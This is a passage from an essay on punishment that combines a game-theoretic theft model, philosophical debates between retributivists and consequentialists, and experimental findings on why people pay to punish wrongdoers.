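If commitment is so useful, thieves might evolve it too. A thief who kept stealing however often he was punished would eventually teach his victim to stop punishing him. Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment*, asked which side is more likely to become rigid. In their game, two players meet for a fixed number of rounds. In each round the thief can steal, and the victim can then give up some of her own payoff to make him lose more than he gained. In one stable outcome, victims punish every theft and thieves learn not to steal. In the other, thieves always steal and victims learn not to punish.

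The theft game shows what decides between them. Suppose the players meet 20 times. A flexible thief gives up after three punishments, and a flexible victim stops punishing after two that failed to stop him. Rigid players never change. The totals are:

| | Flexible thief | Rigid thief |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible victim | Victim −82, thief +68 | Victim −82, thief +68 |
| Rigid victim | Victim −15, thief −6 | Victim −100, thief −40 |

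A flexible victim gives up just before the thief would have, and the thief robs her for the remaining 18 rounds. Rigid victims do better than flexible ones if more than about 21 per cent of thieves are flexible. Thieves lose nothing by being flexible, and save 34 units against a rigid victim. So victims become rigid and thieves stay flexible. If victims held out for three punishments and thieves for only two, the thieves would gain by becoming rigid instead. In general, selection favours rigidity in whichever role would otherwise back down first.

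Victims probably back down first because it is hard to learn to punish by trial and error. Punishing leaves the victim worse off at first and benefits him only later, if the thief stops. A thief gets his gain and his punishment in the same round, so he soon learns whether stealing leaves him better off.

Morris and colleagues combined an evolutionary analysis with simulations of learning agents and an experiment on people, and concluded that the outcome depends on how the two sides learn. In an earlier version of this work, *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, three of the same researchers (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014) simulated agents that learn by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. The agents reproduced according to the rewards they actually earned, but they learned from an inherited reward function that could differ from those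 rewards. An agent could therefore inherit a taste for punishing thieves even though punishing reduced the rewards it earned.

The agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong for experience to remove. They also evolved a bias against stealing, but it was weak, so they soon learned to rob victims who didn't punish. Human participants behaved in much the same way, stealing flexibly and punishing resolutely. The inherited taste for punishment plays the same role as the angry victim's 1.2 units of satisfaction, but the thief learns about it by being punished, since he has no face to read.

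Rigid retaliation can protect wrongdoers too. Some birds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and retaliate if the host throws the egg or chick out. Retaliating does nothing for the lost chick, but *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* explains that it can benefit the parasite's future chicks if hosts can learn to tolerate them. Hosts benefit from being able to learn this only when many parasites already retaliate. The evolutionary argument works equally well for these parasites, even though they are in the position of the extortionist rather than the victim.

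A perfectly rational victim would not make the flexible victim's mistake. If she knew the thief would give up after three punishments, she would accept a loss of 15 to avoid one of 82. Rigidity makes up for short-sighted learning in this case, so she doesn't need it here, but she would need it against a thief who also looks ahead and expects her to give in.

### Contracts, rules and readable programs

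Such a victim can commit herself without anger. Reed and DeScioli mention a merchant who wins a lender's trust by signing a contract under which the law will punish him if he fails to repay. Similarly, the victim could deposit 2 units with a third party and agree to forfeit them if she lets a theft go unpunished. After a theft, she loses 1 unit if she punishes and 2 if she doesn't, so she punishes. A potential thief who knows about the agreement won't steal, and she keeps her deposit.

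The thief may try to buy her off. With a deposit of 2, she would drop the punishment for a little over 1 unit, and he would still gain nearly 3. The deposit must be above 5 to make theft unprofitable even for a thief who bargains well, because she then demands more than 4 to let him go. An angry victim can also be bought off, and she can't choose how angry she gets as she could choose the size of a deposit. Punishing is worth only 0.2 to her on balance, so she would accept a payment of 0.3 unless her anger also makes her refuse the thief's money.

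The third party might also agree to cancel the contract. He receives nothing if she punishes, so after a theft she could pay him half a unit to release her, and both would gain. She therefore needs someone who would lose more by releasing her than she would pay, such as a firm whose business depends on enforcing its contracts.

A published rule, such as a shop's notice that it prosecutes every shoplifter, binds the shop only if making exceptions would harm it. Exceptions usually do harm it if later customers hear about them, so rules work better for agents with many dealings than for a victim who meets one thief. Accepting excuses weakens a rule. If the shop lets off people who steal from hunger, and a thief can convincingly plead hunger more than a third of the time, the theft game's penalty no longer deters him. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* describes a similar problem in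 a model of trust. A community can keep trusting people who seem to have failed to contribute because of hardship, as long as most people are patient and hardship is difficult to fake. When people are less patient and faking is easier, cooperation survives only if the community ignores the excuse.

An agent that runs on a program can let others read that program. An instruction to punish theft then deters thieves as anger does, but without a feeling or an expression. This threat can be faked too, since the agent could show one program and run another, or change the program after the theft. A potential thief needs proof that the program he read is the one that will run after he steals. He also has to be able to predict what it will do, which is difficult if the program reasons about whether to punish.

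A perfectly rational agent doesn't need anger to make its threats believable if it can commit to punishing in a way that others can check and it can't undo. It also wastes less than an angry victim does. It has no reason to commit itself when no thief will know about the commitment, whereas an angry victim may punish at a loss to herself even when the thief had no way of knowing her temper. A calm victim who can't make such a commitment or change what she wants does worse than a visibly angry one, however well she reasons.

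Anger has the advantage of covering wrongs that nobody thought to put in a contract. An agent could adopt a broader rule, such as punishing anyone who takes unfair advantage of it, but it would then have to recognise unfair advantage in situations its designer never imagined. People do this through the appraisal that triggers anger.

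## Whether desert gives a rational agent a reason to punish

A contract or a temper makes the victim ready to punish, which helps her because of what that readiness achieves. Retributivists claim that there is also a reason to punish the thief even if doing so achieves nothing, because the thief deserves it. Philosophers have argued about this for more than two thousand years.

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), the teacher Protagoras says that punishing someone merely because he did wrong is "unreasoning vengeance like a wild beast". He says that a person who punishes with reason knows he can't undo what happened, and punishes to deter the offender and anyone who sees the punishment from doing wrong in the future. Plato's *Laws* makes the same point: a thief first compensates his victim and then receives a further penalty, so that he and those who see him corrected will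 learn to hate injustice.

Immanuel Kant took the opposite view in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He imagines the people of an island who agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He says they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, so that the murderer gets what his deeds deserve and they don't share his guilt. Duindam explains in *How can punishment be justified?* that for Kant a court can't consider whether a punishment would be useful until it has found the person punishable, and even then usefulness can't change the sentence. Kant's court would refuse a condemned man's offer to undergo dangerous medical experiments in return for his life, whatever doctors might learn from them.

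The islanders have no society left to protect, though the murderer could still kill someone elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), drawing on the legal philosopher Michael Moore, describes a case without that risk, in which a convicted rapist has become too ill to offend again. The judge could let him live on a tropical island, as long as he is regularly filmed in prison clothes so that the public believes he is serving hard time. If nobody ever finds out, this deters other people as well as a real sentence would. Many people still feel that he should suffer something worse. Moore thinks they are right, because an offender's desert is enough to justify punishing him. *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* quotes him as saying that the good punishment achieves is "that someone who deserves it gets it."

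Protagoras's argument doesn't refute the view that desert gives a reason to punish. Repaying a loan doesn't undo the borrowing, but the borrowing is still the reason to repay it. A retributivist can likewise say that the theft is the reason to punish a thief, without hoping to undo it. This leaves three separate questions: whether it is irrational to want retribution, whether retribution is morally justified, and whether people who talk about desert are only rationalising their anger.

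### Whether wanting retribution is irrational

On Hume's view of reason, wanting the guilty to suffer for its own sake is not irrational. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. If an agent wants the guilty to suffer, punishing them is a means to something she wants. Protagoras compared people who punish only because of a past wrong to wild beasts, but on Hume's view such people may be cruel and need not be reasoning badly.

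Retributive preferences can also be consistent. Suppose that punishing a guilty thief is worth 1.2 units to the victim, that she counts punishing an innocent person as a loss of 10, and that punishing takes 1 unit either way. If g is the chance that the suspect is guilty, she punishes him when

1.2g − 10(1 − g) > 1,

which requires her to be more than 98 per cent sure. Something like the criminal courts' standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt follows from her goals. If she refused to accept any risk at all of punishing an innocent person, she could never punish anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most retributivists also accept trade-offs among the guilty. They would let one offender go in order to punish two who deserve it equally, as prosecutors often do in plea bargains.

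Kant thought reason itself sets some ends. He called the law of punishment a categorical imperative, a command that applies to people whatever they want. On his view, then, a rational agent who cared nothing about desert would still have to punish. Kant argues that a thief makes all property insecure, including his own. That may show that the thief can't complain if someone punishes him, but it doesn't show that anyone has to give something up to punish him.

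The philosopher Bernard Williams held a view closer to Hume's. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. A robbed victim who cares only about her own units can deliberate perfectly and still let the thief go. If Williams is right, desert gives her no reason to punish. A Kantian who disagrees would have to show what mistake she makes by ignoring desert.

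### Whether anyone deserves to suffer

A consistent goal isn't necessarily a good one, since spite can be consistent too. H. L. A. Hart called retribution "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy" that combines two evils, wickedness and suffering, into a good. Wiegman (2014) opens *Anger and Punishment* with a passage from Derek Parfit, who believed that nobody could ever deserve to suffer. When the islanders execute their prisoner, they add another death without helping his victims.

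Retributivists answer that suffering isn't always bad. Grief is painful, but it would be worse to feel nothing when someone you love has died. Similarly, they say, suffering can be the right thing for a wrongdoer to undergo. Victor Tadros objects that if this were true, a person who was already suffering could make her suffering valuable by committing a crime. Retributivists can reply that the harm of the crime outweighs any value it gives her suffering, or that suffering has this value only when it is imposed as punishment. The second reply is better, because it doesn't require anyone to keep a lifelong account of each person's good deeds, bad deeds and happiness.

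Some retributivists try to derive desert from a more general principle. Herbert Morris argued in 1968 that people who obey the law accept a burden, that a criminal gains an unfair advantage by not accepting it, and that punishment takes this advantage away. This fits the theft game quite well, since the thief gains 4 and taking 4 from him would remove his advantage, though it wouldn't explain the other 2 units of the 6-unit penalty. It fits violence badly, because a fraudster may gain much more than someone who kills in anger, yet most people consider the killing far worse. Morris's critics add that murder is wrong because of what it does to the victim, not because the murderer has taken advantage of everyone who refrained.

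Even if the thief deserves to suffer, it doesn't follow that any particular person should make him suffer. David Dolinko gives the example of a father who leaves almost everything to a worthless son and very little to a loving one. The loving son may deserve half, but nobody is entitled to take it from his brother and give it to him. A retributivist therefore also has to show that wrongdoers lose their right not to be punished, and that someone has reason to bear the cost of punishing them. American states spent over $51 billion on prisons and other corrections in 2015, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it implausible that desert alone could justify spending that much if it didn't greatly reduce crime.

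### Punishing an innocent person

The instrumental view has a different problem. Deterrence requires people to believe that the authorities have punished the offender, and that belief can be false. Duindam describes a state whose people think a woman named Cecile has committed a horrendous crime. The authorities know she is innocent but can't find the real culprit. Punishing her would deter others and make the public feel safer. If those benefits are large enough, an agent that wants only to prevent harm should punish her.

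In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls discussed an official version of this, which he called "telishment". It allows officials to secretly frame an innocent person during a wave of similar crimes if they think this will benefit society. Rawls argued that a utilitarian, who judges by total welfare, would be unlikely to set up such an institution. Officials could abuse the power, and people who learned about the system could not tell whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be next. The institution would also weaken its own threat of punishment, as a device that sometimes punishes honest people does.

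This is a good argument against an institution, but it doesn't rule out a single official framing one person when he is certain that nobody will find out. By the definition used here, the official isn't punishing his victim, since he doesn't believe that the victim did anything. But pointing this out doesn't solve the problem. Hart called this kind of reply a "definitional stop", because it renames the act without showing that the act is wrong.

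A better reply is that an instrumental punisher can have goals besides preventing crime. If she also cares about not harming innocent people, she can refuse to frame anyone and still choose every punishment for its results. But she then treats harm to the innocent as worse than the same harm to the guilty, and a retributivist will say she has conceded part of his case.

Severe penalties raise a similar difficulty. Duindam imagines a death penalty for driving more than ten miles an hour over the speed limit, which frightens drivers so much that it saves more lives than it takes. Most people would still reject the law, because no speeding driver deserves to die.

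### Separating the rule from the case

Rawls and Hart both tried to keep what is convincing in the retributive and utilitarian views of punishment by applying each to a different question. In Rawls's example, a boy asks his father why a certain man went to jail, and the father answers that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the answer is to protect good people from bad ones. A legislator considers future effects when deciding which laws to have, and a judge considers what the offender did when applying them.

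According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart separated the questions of why to have a system of punishment, whom to punish, and how much. He thought the system's purpose was to reduce crime, but that courts should punish only people who have broken the law. One advantage of this restriction is that people can avoid punishment by choosing to obey.

Critics ask what role desert plays in Hart's view. If an offender deserves up to five years, there seems to be some reason to give him what he deserves, a conclusion Hart meant to avoid. A defender could say instead that offenders forfeit their protection against punishment, but it is then harder to explain why a murderer forfeits more than a burglar without appealing to desert.

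These mixed views resemble Gauthier's argument that a good policy can justify an act that does no good by itself. In 1985 the philosopher Warren Quinn made an even closer argument, that people who may threaten punishment to protect themselves may also carry it out. Lewis's objection applies here too, since a reason to make a threat isn't automatically a reason to carry it out. A judge, unlike the victim in the theft game, has accepted an office and would probably lose it if she ignored the rules, so she has further reasons to follow them.

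Wiegman points out that even someone who cares only about results may want courts to punish according to guilt. If courts decided each case by its effects, rich offenders could offer something more useful than their punishment. He cites Jason Beckman, who offered $19 million for leniency before he was sentenced for a Ponzi scheme. But Wiegman also imagines an official who fakes a murderer's execution. The official's mercy reforms the murderer completely, and she prospers under another name. If the secret is safe, the public policy has had its full effect, so anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong wants punishment for its own sake.

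### Punishment as condemnation

Joel Feinberg offered another explanation of why a fake sentence seems inadequate. In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), he argued that punishment expresses a community's condemnation. By punishing a crime, a state can disown what the offender did and show that it takes the victim's rights seriously. If it does nothing, people may conclude that it approves of the crime or doesn't care.

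Jean Hampton applied a similar idea to the victim. She thought a wrongdoer falsely claims, through his act, that the victim is his inferior, and that punishment corrects this claim by defeating him. Critics reply that giving the victim a turn at being "lord", as Hampton put it, shows who won but not that the two are equal.

The main difficulty for these theories is explaining why condemnation has to hurt. A court could just announce that the offender did wrong, and Feinberg himself imagined a solemn public ritual that would condemn a criminal without further penalty. Antony Duff answers that a burden helps the offender to focus on what he did, repent and make amends. That may be true of some offenders, but others may only become more resentful. Duff's answer also makes the suffering a means to repentance.

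The need to show that a message is serious doesn't by itself give the victim in the theft game a reason to harm the thief, unless people have come to understand harm as the only serious way of sending it. A penalty could be said to show that the community means what it says, which words alone do not. But in this game the victim shows she is serious by giving up 1 unit, and she could destroy that unit publicly without taking 6 from the thief.

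### Whether desert rationalises anger

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), argues that theories of desert are mostly stories that people tell to make sense of their anger. He compares retributivists with a woman named Alice, who says she judges the people she dates by their wit, charm and kindness. In fact, she has liked everyone who was at least six foot four and nobody who was shorter. Her friends can suspect that she is rationalising without examining each of her reasons, because height predicts her judgments and has little to do with the reasons she gives.

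Greene thinks anger predicts people's judgments about punishment. He cites experiments in which people's outrage closely tracked how severely they wanted to punish, while information about deterrence made little difference. He also assumes that natural selection produced this anger because it helped people to cooperate. Kant said that wrongdoers should suffer whether or not it does any good, and anger happens to make people want the same thing. Kant could explain the match by saying that God gave people emotions that support morality, but philosophers who don't accept that explanation need another one.

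In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene concludes that the taste for justice is probably "a useful illusion". The John Howard Society of Canada's *The desire to punish* quotes his comparison with food, which people experience as tasty in itself, not just as a means to nutrition. He warns against punishment that "tastes good but does more harm than good", and the society adds that judges and prosecutors share this taste with everyone else.

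*Deontology Defended* (Heinzelmann 2018), a reply to Greene's later work, takes his central claim to be that such judgments come from certain emotions and not from reason. One objection is that evolution also explains why people think pain is bad, and those who judge punishment by its results rely on that belief. Greene accepts that weighing harms and benefits probably involves emotion, but he distinguishes this from the alarm-like emotions that simply make an act feel required or forbidden. The difference may explain why some judgments are more flexible than others, but it doesn't show that the flexible ones are true.

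Moore replies by looking at guilt instead of anger. He imagines that he has committed a terrible crime and hopes he would "feel guilty unto death" and welcome his punishment. Guilt of this kind isn't vengeful, and he thinks it would be condescending to hold other people to a lower standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. People may demand things of themselves that others have no right to demand of them. Someone who has never committed a serious crime may imagine the experience inaccurately. Guilt may be enough without punishment, or it may itself be unhealthy, as Friedrich Nietzsche thought.

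Jeffrie Murphy, who had defended retributivism for years, later wondered whether a kinder and less angry person would have found it so attractive. His doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't refute retributivism. Greene's argument is strongest against people whose only evidence for desert is that letting the guilty go feels wrong. It would be weaker against someone who could derive desert from a principle they had independent reason to accept, although Morris's and Hampton's attempts to do this don't succeed.

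The argument has less force against an agent who wants the guilty to suffer and claims no further justification. Learning where that desire comes from need not weaken it, just as learning why people like sugar doesn't make it taste less sweet. She may decide that she would rather not have the desire, but she makes no mistake by acting on it while she has it.

### Judging without anger

Retributivists need not approve of anger. Kant held that nobody may punish out of hatred and that we have a duty to forgive, though not to let others trample on our rights. The Roman philosopher Seneca went further in *On Anger*, where he thought a wise judge could impose even a death sentence calmly, as a doctor prescribes a harsh treatment. He also repeated Protagoras's point that a sensible person punishes to prevent wrongs, not because one has occurred. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2017) quotes Seneca's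 description of anger as "eager for revenge though it may drag down the avenger along with it".

Seneca describes how the governor Gnaeus Piso condemned a soldier who had returned from leave without his companion, assuming that the soldier had killed him. Just before the execution, the companion appeared. The centurion stopped the execution and took both men back to Piso, who had all three put to death. He executed the soldier because he had already sentenced him, the centurion for disobeying, and the companion for causing the death of two innocent men. Piso stayed angry after the only reason for his anger was gone, and then found new reasons to punish. Greene thinks people use theories of desert in a similar way, to justify an urge to punish that they already feel.

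In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), Martha Nussbaum argues that anger usually includes a wish for the offender to suffer, and that this wish makes sense only if the victim cares about her status relative to his. Hurting him can't restore what she lost, so believing that it will is magical thinking. But lowering him does raise her relative status. In the theft game, for example, punishing narrows the thief's lead. Nussbaum accepts that this reasoning is coherent but thinks it is bad to care so much about status. She approves only of what she calls transition-anger, in which a person recognizes that something outrageous has happened and turns at once to preventing it in future.

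Nussbaum's argument covers fewer cases than she suggests. An angry victim of theft may want to deter the thief, or may think he deserves to suffer, and neither requires magical thinking or concern about status. Nussbaum could call the wish to deter transition-anger, but the belief that the thief deserves to suffer is the retributive belief itself, and she would need a separate argument against it.

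### Fitting anger

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) treats anger as part of ordinary relationships. If someone steps on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I resent it only in the second case. Resentment is a response to the ill will someone shows. People suspend it towards small children or those with severe mental illness, whom they try to manage or treat instead. Strawson thought that nobody could take that detached attitude to everyone all the time and still have human relationships.

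In the speech in which he condemns vengeance, Protagoras also observes that people pity the ugly or weak but get angry with those who lack virtues they could have learned.

Strawson also thought that accepting an offender's punishment belongs with these attitudes. But an agent can hold the thief responsible, resent what he did and demand an apology without taking 6 units from him. Strawson's argument also depends on what people are like. He allowed that if people could choose whether to give up resentment, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose by it. So for an agent that could make that choice, resentment can be assessed like any other disposition.

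Srinivasan argues that such an assessment leaves out whether anger is apt, or fitting. In a debate at Cambridge in 1965, William F. Buckley told James Baldwin, in effect, that Black Americans would only harm themselves by being angry about racism. Srinivasan grants for the sake of argument that such anger makes things worse, but points out that it can still be apt, just as a belief can be true even though it harms the believer. If an unfaithful lover says, "You shouldn't get angry, because it will make me cheat more," he may be right about what will happen, but he hasn't addressed whether the anger is apt.

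For Srinivasan, a person's anger is apt only if there really was a moral wrong, she knows about it, she is angry because of it, and her anger is in proportion to it. Apt anger is valuable because it is a way of appreciating an injustice and not merely knowing about it, much as someone can appreciate a painting's beauty and not merely know that it is beautiful. People who would suffer for being angry therefore have to choose between responding properly to the world and improving their own position. Srinivasan calls having to make this choice a further injustice.

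Other philosophers have questioned parts of her account. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds it persuasive but notes that it needs an independent theory of what is wrong, since anger is fitting only if something wrong has happened. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, rejects the requirement that a person's own reason for being angry must match the fact that justifies the anger. Lepoutre, in *Rage Inside the Machine*, disputes the assumption that public anger is counterproductive, arguing that it can draw listeners' attention to wrongs they would otherwise miss.

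Even if Srinivasan is right, apt anger doesn't by itself give the victim a reason to punish. She rejects Nussbaum's view that anger always includes a desire for revenge. If a friend betrays me, I may want her to understand what she did and to share some of my pain, without wanting her to break her leg. The robbed victim could be fully justified in her anger and want only that the thief recognise that he wronged her. Taking 6 units from him would satisfy that wish only if it made him see this, and he might instead decide only to rob someone else next time.

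## Why people punish: the experimental evidence

A theft victim who pays to punish the thief may want to stop him from stealing again, to see him suffer, or to make him understand that he wronged her. She may also dislike having less than he does. An ordinary punishment can serve all of these purposes, so watching people punish doesn't reveal which one motivates them. Experimenters design games in which punishment can serve some of these purposes but not others, and see whether people still pay to punish.

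### Strangers who never meet again

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known of these experiments in 2002. Their participants played a public goods game for real money and, in some rounds, could pay to reduce one another's earnings. The experimenters changed the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice. A player who punished a free rider might make him contribute more later, but only to groups she wasn't in. Selfish players would therefore never punish, but the participants often did. Cooperation flourished in the rounds that allowed punishment and broke down in the others.

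Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment and concluded that negative emotions towards free riders drove it. The name fits the effect, because other people benefited, but the motive may not have been altruistic. An angry player might not care whether later groups do better. Such games also tend to let a player pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else, which narrows the gap between them by 2. The experiment shows that people punish when they have nothing to gain, but not whether they do it to reform free riders, to hurt them or to catch up with them.

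### Punishment that its target never discovers

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, ruled out teaching the wrongdoer a lesson as a motive for punishment. In their game, a punisher and a bystander can each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, and the experimenters multiply whatever he receives by a number from 2 to 6. The trustee then returns nothing, a quarter or half of one player's money, while a computer decides what the other player gets back. The punisher then receives another 5 francs and can spend any part of it to make the trustee lose twice the amount spent.

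In some games the trustee learned from a message whether the punisher had punished him, and in others he never found out. He couldn't work it out from his final payment, because he didn't know how much money he had started with or how much the computer had returned. The punishers knew all this and had to pass a quiz on it before playing. The punishers were 111 young men, who each played 54 games against different people.

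The punishers spent more on punishing trustees who returned nothing than trustees who returned half, even when the trustee would never know. The trustee's behaviour had a standardised effect on their spending of 0.74 when the punishment was secret and 0.99 when he would find out. To check whether the punishers merely disliked unequal payoffs, Crockett and colleagues included games in which the computer chose for the trustee. The punishers spent less in those games, so inequality alone doesn't explain the punishment. They also punished on the bystander's behalf, though less, and the evidence for secret punishment was weaker there.

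Someone who punishes in secret at this rate only to make the trustee lose money must value each franc the trustee loses at half a franc or more. That is well above the weight of 0.2 that was enough to make MacIntosh's altered victim punish. Secret punishment also looks retributive, but simple anger at the trustee would have led the punishers to do the same without any thought of desert.

Earlier evidence supported the same conclusion. In an experiment by Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak, punishments took effect only after all the rounds were over, and *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reports that this made no significant difference to how much people punished. But the punished players eventually learned of their punishment, so it might still have affected how they treated people outside the laboratory.

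### What people say about their motives

People often mention deterrence when asked why they punish, but their decisions suggest otherwise. Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson (2002) gave people descriptions of hypothetical crimes. Crockett and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that the sentences people chose depended more on how serious the crime was than on how likely such crimes were in future. Greene relied on similar findings when he argued that theories of desert are rationalisations of anger.

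Crockett and colleagues compared their punishers' stated motives with how they had spent their money. On a scale from 1 to 5, the punishers rated deterrence at 3.06 on average and retribution at 1.75. Those who rated deterrence higher tended to show a larger increase in spending when the trustee would find out about the punishment than when he wouldn't (a correlation of 0.42). But their ratings of retribution had almost no relation to how much more they spent on secretly punishing trustees who had chosen to return nothing (0.02). Perhaps they didn't recognise the retributive motive in themselves, or were embarrassed to admit it.

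### Whether the target gets the message

The punishers in that experiment spent more when the trustee would find out. They may have hoped that he would treat the next person better, or, as Crockett and colleagues acknowledge, they may have wanted to upset him as well as reduce his earnings. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* reviews several other experiments that suggest people want wrongdoers to understand what is happening to them. Molnar and colleagues (2020) found that people would choose a milder punishment if the target would read why he had lost the money. Xiao and Houser (2005) found that people punished less when they could tell the target how they felt. Funk and colleagues (2014) found that punishing was more satisfying when the wrongdoer responded, especially if he seemed to have changed. According to *Punishment is organized around principles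 of communicative inference*, people also expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

These participants gave up some of the wrongdoer's suffering in order to explain themselves, so they wanted more than to make the wrongdoer suffer. They were closer to Srinivasan's betrayed friend, who wants the other person to understand what she did. Their choices are also a partial answer to the critics who asked Feinberg and Duff why condemnation has to hurt, because people who could put their condemnation into words often thought it needed to hurt less.

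The same review introduces a new experiment on whether punishers care if their message has an effect on the person punished. The analysis covered 203 people who had understood the rules of a public goods game, in which they could pay 1 cent to take 4 from another player. Some knew beforehand that they would later learn whether the others regretted their contributions and what they would contribute in a similar game. The researchers expected these people to punish more, but found no significant difference. How much more a person had contributed than the rest of the group did predict punishment.

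This is weak evidence that punishers don't care about reforming free riders. About 70 per cent of the participants punished nobody, perhaps because most people contributed generously. Someone who only wanted a free rider to improve would punish him just as much without learning the result, because learning it wouldn't change the free rider's behaviour. The experiment tests whether people will pay more when they can watch their punishment work, and wanting to watch it work is a different motive from wanting the free rider to improve.

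### Six games and nine strategies

The studies so far compare averages, which can hide differences between people. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, instead tried to identify each person's strategy. They recruited representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, 2,010 people in all, who played six one-shot games online. In each game, another player either steals 20 pence or does nothing, and the participant decides for both cases whether to pay 10 pence to punish him. The punishment costs him 30 pence, except in game D. The payoffs below are in pence, with the participant's first and the thief's second:

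| Game | Start | After a theft | After punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the thief is still poorer | 70, 10 | 50, 30 | 40, 0 |
| B: the theft makes them equal | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | 40, 20 |
| C: as B, but a computer decides whether he steals | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | 40, 20 |
| D: as B, but he loses only 10 if punished | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |
| E: the theft makes the thief richer | 70, 50 | 50, 70 | 40, 40 |
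| F: the thief robs a third player, listed last | 100, 70, 70 | 100, 90, 50 | 90, 60, 50 |

Each motive implies a different pattern across the twelve decisions. Someone who wants to deter people from harming her again punishes thieves in games A, B, D and E. She has no reason to punish in C, where the thief had no choice, or in F, where he robbed somebody else. Someone who only dislikes having less than the other player punishes in E alone, because that is the only game in which theft puts the thief ahead of her. Claessens and colleagues counted a person as following a strategy only if all twelve decisions matched:

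| Strategy | Punishes | UK (1,014 people) | US (996 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Nobody | 426 (42.0%) | 447 (44.9%) |
| Avoid having less | Thieves in E | 67 (6.6%) | 62 (6.2%) |
| Make everyone more equal | Thieves in E and F | 65 (6.4%) | 71 (7.1%) |
| Enforce a norm | Thieves in A, B, D, E and F | 8 (0.8%) | 16 (1.6%) |
| Deter | Thieves in A, B, D and E | 9 (0.9%) | 6 (0.6%) |
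| Take revenge | Thieves in A to E | 6 (0.6%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Improve relative position | Everyone, except in D | 3 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Get ahead | Thieves in B and C | 2 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Punish only the harmless | Non-thieves in every game | 0 | 0 |
| No exact match | | 428 (42.2%) | 388 (39.0%) |

The most common strategy by far was never to punish. Of the 321 people who punished and matched a strategy, 265 followed one of the two that reduce inequality, and only 50 followed deterrence, norm enforcement or revenge.

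These numbers leave out most of the punishers. Never punishing is itself a strategy, so the 816 people without an exact match must mainly have punished in some other pattern. Some punished thieves in every game, some punished everybody, and a common pattern was to punish only the thief in game F. Claessens and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model to the whole sample, allowing for occasional mistakes. Never punishing was still the most likely strategy, followed by making everyone more equal, but norm enforcement and getting ahead now came next. When they added punishing only in game F as a tenth strategy, support for the egalitarian strategy fell. Game F is hard to interpret because it is the only game with a third-party victim and also the one in which theft creates the largest gap.

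Punishment also can't deter anyone in a one-shot game. Someone who punishes only to deter, and who understands that she won't meet the thief again, would punish nobody, so this study would count her among the people who never punish. The few people who matched the deterrence pattern behaved as if they could deter thieves when they couldn't. The study can show that many people punish when they can't deter anyone, but not how many would punish to deter if they could.

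The evidence that inequality motivates punishment is also less direct than the labels suggest. The computer decides only in game C, where theft makes the players equal. In E and F, where the inequality strategies require punishment, the theft is always deliberate. Someone who punishes only in E may dislike having less, or she may be angry at deliberate theft but willing to pay for revenge only when the thief ends up ahead of her. The second explanation fits Crockett and colleagues' finding that people punish deliberate unfairness more than the same result from a computer. But as Claessens and colleagues note, other experiments have found people paying to reduce gaps that nobody in the game had caused.

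The price probably kept many people from punishing. Of those who never punished, 72 per cent agreed that they hadn't wanted to pay but would have punished if it had been free. Agreement was low in the whole sample, which Claessens and colleagues take as a sign that people weren't very sensitive to the price, but people who did pay would naturally disagree with the statement. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, successive groups played a contribution game and passed on advice. When punishing was free, its frequency stayed high throughout. In one series where it cost a cent, punishment fell to nothing by the fourth group and then recovered.

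Participants who divided money more prosocially in a separate task were more likely never to punish, and those of them who did punish were more likely to follow the egalitarian strategy. Religious and conservative participants were more likely to punish at least once. People also had some insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they were enforcing a norm or making payoffs more equal tended to act accordingly, but those who said they were deterring thieves did not clearly do so. Crockett and colleagues found that stated deterrence did match behaviour, but they measured it by comparing open with secret punishment, and only 15 people in the present study fitted the deterrence pattern exactly. The results should also be treated with caution because 38 per cent of participants doubted that their decisions affected anyone else's money.

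### Anger, guilt and retaliation

Most of these games end after the punishment, but outside the laboratory the target can usually retaliate. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2007), in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, allow retaliation in their game. The first player starts with 150 points and the second with 100. The first can give up 50 points, which the experimenters multiply by six, so the second receives 300. The second then returns 150, 50 or nothing. The first can then spend 1 point to take away 4 of the second's, the second can retaliate at the same rate, and they continue in turn until one of them stops or runs out of points. Before each decision, the players rate how strongly they feel several emotions.

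The researchers had 136 students play this game twice, each time with a different partner, while another 26 played without punishment. The first players punished in about two thirds of the cases where they got back less than 150 points. They were more likely to punish if they were angry, and they were angrier if they had expected more or thought the low return unfair. The second players retaliated in 40 per cent of the cases where they could, although they had behaved selfishly to begin with.

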